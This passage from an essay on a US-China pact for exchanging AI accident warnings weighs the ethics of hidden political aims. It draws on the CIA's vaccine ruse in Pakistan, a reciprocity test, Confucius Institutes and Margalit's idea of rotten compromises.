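Even an innocent hope can lead officials to treat their partners as people to be improved. Officials who expect to educate the Chinese may listen less carefully when Chinese engineers know more than they do. Williams discusses an interpretation of Kant that goes further, in which a state is a moral person with its own way of making decisions, and manipulating those decisions wrongs it even without force. The argument is less persuasive when the state's own citizens have so little part in its decisions, but it still applies to some extent to the engineers and officials whom the Americans would be trying to improve.

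The greatest danger of a hidden aim is that its exposure could undermine the safety benefit. In 2011 the CIA used a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover while trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad. *In Vaccines We Trust?*, by Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, estimates that after the ruse became public, vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in districts with more support for Islamist parties, relative to districts with less. In 2014 the White House said that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes in this way.

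An incident channel would have the same weakness. If Beijing discovered that Washington was using the channel's meetings to recruit political allies, it might doubt the warnings too, and a hospital could lose hours it needed to contain an intrusion. Someone who thinks lying to a dictatorship is sometimes permissible can still object to lying inside a safety agreement, because much of the risk falls on bystanders.

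### If China had the same hope

To apply the reciprocity test, we consider whether a democracy would accept the same conduct from China. Suppose Chinese officials hope that Americans who work with them on AI accidents will come to admire one-party rule. If they kept the hope to themselves, nobody in Washington would have much reason to object. If Xi mentioned it in a speech, some members of Congress would call the pact a trap, but the warnings about accidents would be just as useful. If Chinese officials secretly used the meetings to promote sympathetic Americans, the FBI would investigate.

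American law makes a similar distinction. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 generally allows people to do political work in the United States for a foreign government, but requires them to register and disclose it.

Americans have not always been satisfied with disclosure, however. China's Confucius Institutes, partly funded by the Chinese government, taught Chinese language and culture at American universities. In 2009 a senior Party official openly described them as an important part of China's propaganda abroad. American critics accused the institutes of discouraging discussion of subjects such as Taiwan and Tibet, and Congress restricted some funding for universities that hosted them. The number of institutes fell from about 100 in 2019 to fewer than five in 2023. So if Washington added a programme to a safety pact and openly said it was meant to liberalize Chinese engineers,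 it should expect Beijing to refuse.

A liberal may answer that the cases aren't equivalent, because freedom is better than one-party rule and Americans can hear and reject China's arguments, while Chinese citizens often can't hear American ones. Both points are fair, and they support defending free speech openly. But the reciprocity test compares only methods, so an American who would call a secret Chinese programme deceptive can't call a secret American one honest just because her values are better.

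### Agreements to refuse

Some agreements would be wrong even if the parties made them openly. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit defended most political compromises, including many that sacrifice some justice for peace. He made an exception for "rotten" compromises, which establish or maintain a regime that systematically treats people with cruelty and humiliation. He argued that governments should refuse these whatever they stand to gain. Ferrara contrasts Margalit's detailed analysis with Gray's vague limits.

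Margalit defended the wartime alliance with Stalin against Hitler, but condemned the Allies' agreement at Yalta in 1945 to return Soviet citizens, many against their will, to a state that sent large numbers of them to labour camps. By this standard, an exchange of accident warnings with China is acceptable, because it protects people in both countries and does little to help the Party repress anyone. A clause that required American companies to identify Chinese dissidents who used their models would make the pact rotten, or very close to it.

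If American officials accepted such a clause on the grounds that continued contact will eventually make China freer, the dissidents would go to prison now, and that freedom might never come.
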